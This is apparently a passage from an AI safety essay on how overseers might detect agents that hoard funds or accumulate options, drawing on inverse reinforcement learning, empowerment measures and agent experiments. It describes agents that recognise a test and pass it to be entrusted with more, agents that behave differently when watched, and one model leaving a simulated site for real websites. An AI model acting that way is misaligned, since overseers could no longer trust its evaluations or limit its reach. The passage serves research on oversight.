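The most direct test is to tell the agent its objective and all the relevant facts, give it an easy way to spend the fund, and see whether it does. The overseer should first stop the fund from growing, because otherwise an agent that cares only about the donor's aims may still have good reason to wait.

A short delay can be justified. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the message naming project A is genuine, and can confirm it at the next step. If the message is false, B is the right project. Spending now is worth 0.95 and checking first is worth 0.99, so the agent should check first.

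An agent that values money only slightly can pass the test. Suppose it gets a utility of c for each step it holds the fund. At γ = 0.99, holding the fund forever is worth 100c. If the agent expects no answer, it will keep the fund as long as 100c is more than 0.5. Once it knows which project is right, it will spend the fund if 100c is less than 1. An agent with c between 0.005 and 0.01 therefore holds the fund while uninformed and spends it when the answer comes, just as an agent that was only waiting for information would. The overseer can tell the two apart by saying that no answer will ever come, since only the agent that values money would then keep the fund.

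An agent that wants money for its own sake may also recognise the test and give up a small fund so that people will entrust it with a large one. Suppose one agent in ten is a hoarder, and 80% of the time hoarders recognise the test and spend the fund to pass it. If everyone else passes, then passing lowers the chance that an agent is a hoarder only from 10% to about 8%, while failing shows that it is one. Overseers can make the test harder to recognise by hiding it among ordinary tasks with similar stakes, but they can't be sure that the agent hasn't noticed.

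### Different goals, same behaviour

Even a complete record of what an agent does may not reveal its goals. Suppose two agents each hold the fund, with γ = 0.99. The first gets nothing from holding it, while the second gets 0.01 for every step it holds the fund and a bonus of 1 when it spends it. If the second agent never spends, its discounted income is worth 1. If it spends at some later step, its discounted income until then and the discounted bonus also add up to 1. Every plan is therefore worth 1 more to the second agent than to the first, so both rank the plans the same way even though only the second values money for its own sake.

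Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods for inferring goals from behaviour and give the general result. An agent's policy stays the same if its reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s becomes

r(s, a) + γE[φ(s′)] − φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and φ assigns any number to each state. In the example, φ is −1 while the fund is unspent and 0 afterwards. The agent's beliefs and discount factor may also be unknown. With ten states and two actions, a policy provides 10 numbers, while the rewards, beliefs and discount factor contain 211 unknowns by Rawat and Rust's count.

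An agent's beliefs can cause the same delay as a goal of accumulating options. An agent convinced that it has a 2% chance of being told its objective at each step will wait forever if nobody ever tells it. An overseer who knows that no answer is coming might think the agent is accumulating options for their own sake.

Changing the environment can separate agents that otherwise behave identically. If each of the two agents has a 2% chance per step of learning which project is right, both wait. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance per step of losing the fund. For the first agent, waiting is worth 0.57 and spending 0.50, so it still waits. For the second, waiting is worth 1.43 and spending 1.50, so it spends at once. The second agent likes holding money, so it has more to lose if the fund disappears.

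Rawat and Rust describe a proof that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can identify an agent's rewards up to a constant. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, for one class of problems, observing optimal behaviour under two discount rates is enough. These results support observing an agent under varied conditions, but only if the observer knows how the agent thinks the world works and the agent's goals stay the same throughout. An agent that behaves differently when it suspects a test may not appear to have the same goals throughout.

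If the goal is known, behaviour can instead reveal beliefs. Rawat and Rust mention a study that inferred what professional tennis players believe about their serves by assuming they want to win. An overseer could similarly give an agent a simple, fixed goal in a simulation and use its delays to estimate how likely it thinks an answer is.

Justified waiting is harder to identify when an agent may want information for its own sake. *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (Barendregt, Gold and colleagues, 2025) simulated foragers that had to find the better of two food sources, which could change places. Some foragers maximised reward and others maximised information. Both kinds shifted between exploring and exploiting in similar ways as conditions changed. The reward-seekers earned slightly more on average, while the information-seekers earned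 more consistently. Telling them apart required examining their choices under many combinations of how often the sources changed places and how reliable the feedback was.

### Empowerment as a substitute for POWER

An overseer might prefer to measure directly whether an agent is accumulating options. POWER is a natural measure, but computing it means finding the best policy for each of many reward functions. That is feasible in a gridworld, but not on the open web, where nobody can list all the states.

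*Empowerment* measures, in bits, how much information an agent's actions can carry about the states that follow, without using reward functions. An agent with two actions has one bit of empowerment if they reliably lead to different states, and zero if they lead to the same state. An agent in the hall with nine exits can leave through any of them or stay, so it has log₂ 10 bits, or about 3.3.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate a version based on the actions an agent actually tends to choose. For a state s, an action a and a later state s*, they average

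log[P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s)],

where s* is a random number of steps ahead. The expression is large if knowing the action makes the later state much easier to predict. Their method, EELMA, converts written descriptions of states and actions into lists of numbers. It then trains one model to match present states with later ones, and another that also receives the action. The difference between their scores gives the estimate. In two simple puzzles where the researchers could calculate the true values, the estimates ranked states in nearly the right order, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

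On simulated websites, agents with higher empowerment usually did better. The rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 in three of four groups of tasks, but there was no such pattern in the shopping tasks, possibly because they depended more on reasoning about prices. High empowerment was sometimes misleading. One model left the simulated Reddit site for real websites in 40% of its runs, which raised its empowerment but didn't help it finish its tasks. On a set of customer-service tasks that the agents nearly always failed, smaller models had higher empowerment because they invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages.

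This measure has a more basic weakness for detecting accumulation. An agent that always waits has zero effective empowerment, however large its fund, because an action that never varies carries no information. The overseer could instead measure the most information that the agent's actions could carry. But an agent that can fund A, fund B or wait has at most log₂ 3 bits (about 1.6), whether its fund is worth $1,000 or $1 billion. More money increases empowerment only if it makes new outcomes possible.

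### Do present agents act too late or too early?

Coding and search agents often continue after they could have stopped, but in other experiments language models commit too early. In bandit problems, according to *When Greedy Wins* (2025), they tend to stick with whichever option has given the best rewards so far. Training improved their performance. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents assigned each of 50 consecutive tasks to one of two partners, and the experiment was run 30 times. The agents usually settled on one partner within the first few rounds, and often it was the worse one. A standard bandit algorithm tried both partners and then mostly used the better one.

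An agent can also settle too early and search for too long in the same run. In one task from *Failing to Explore* (2026), models had to find the highest point of an unknown landscape in a limited number of tries. They often settled near a minor peak early and spent most of their remaining tries close to it. Simple programs that explored first and then exploited what they had found did better at every limit tested. Judged only by their number of tries, the models would seem patient, although they had stopped considering most of the landscape.

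The evidence on overthinking is similarly mixed. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,908 runs by 19 models on software tasks. Another model scored each run from 0 to 10 for how much the agent relied on its own reasoning instead of feedback from its environment. Models built for reasoning averaged 3.5 and the others 2.2, and models with higher scores solved fewer tasks. But the score combines different problems. An agent gets a high score for planning endlessly, for taking several actions without waiting for the results, or for giving up because it predicts failure. More reasoning effort also didn't raise the score of OpenAI's o1, which averaged 2.8 at a low setting and 2.4 at a high one.

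Some agents get the balance roughly right. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), most models outperformed human participants, including on the Iowa Gambling Task, where players learn by experience which card decks pay best. Extensive exploration is not necessarily a fault either. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) found that more successful coding agents explored more. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran over 7,000 exploratory commands, partly by sending other agents to study the code. The worst results came from agents that kept changing the same files without testing them.

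One reason agents misjudge when to stop may be that they don't know how uncertain they are. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) gave agents estimates of their own uncertainty or of the state of the environment, which helped them better balance the effort of exploring against the quality of the result.

There is less evidence on when agents ask people for clarification, and it points towards acting too early. *CaRT* (2025) notes that language models typically answer a user's query without seeking more information. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a standard for judging them, though it is a theoretical analysis and doesn't show how closely present agents meet it. At its last opportunity to ask, an agent with probability b of being right should ask if

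f + (1 − q)L < (1 − b)L,

where f is the cost of asking, q is the chance that the helper is right and L is the loss from a mistake. If f is 1, q is 95% and L is 10, the agent should ask when it is less than 85% confident. Earlier in the task, it may do better to keep working, because further evidence could make the question unnecessary.

### Taking more than the task requires

Most of these experiments concern information and provide little evidence about whether agents hoard money or seek access they don't need. Song and colleagues studied access by removing the automatic login from a simulated shop's administration site, so that an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. Entering valid details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid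 ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can.) The measure therefore identified a moment when the agent gained control. But the agent needed to log in to do its job, so the result doesn't show that it sought more access than the task required. Researchers could test for that by offering a second account that opened other parts of the site but was useless for the task.

Long business simulations, in which an agent runs a small company for months of simulated time, could help researchers study hoarding if the agent's score is not its final wealth. When it is, a growing bank balance only shows that the agent is following instructions. A more informative simulation would give the company a purpose that uses up its money, such as building a clinic for a known price, and no reward for money left over. Researchers could then record how long the agent kept trading after it could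 afford the clinic. They could also vary the growth of the business and the deadline for building, to see whether the agent was waiting for a better clinic or just keeping the money.
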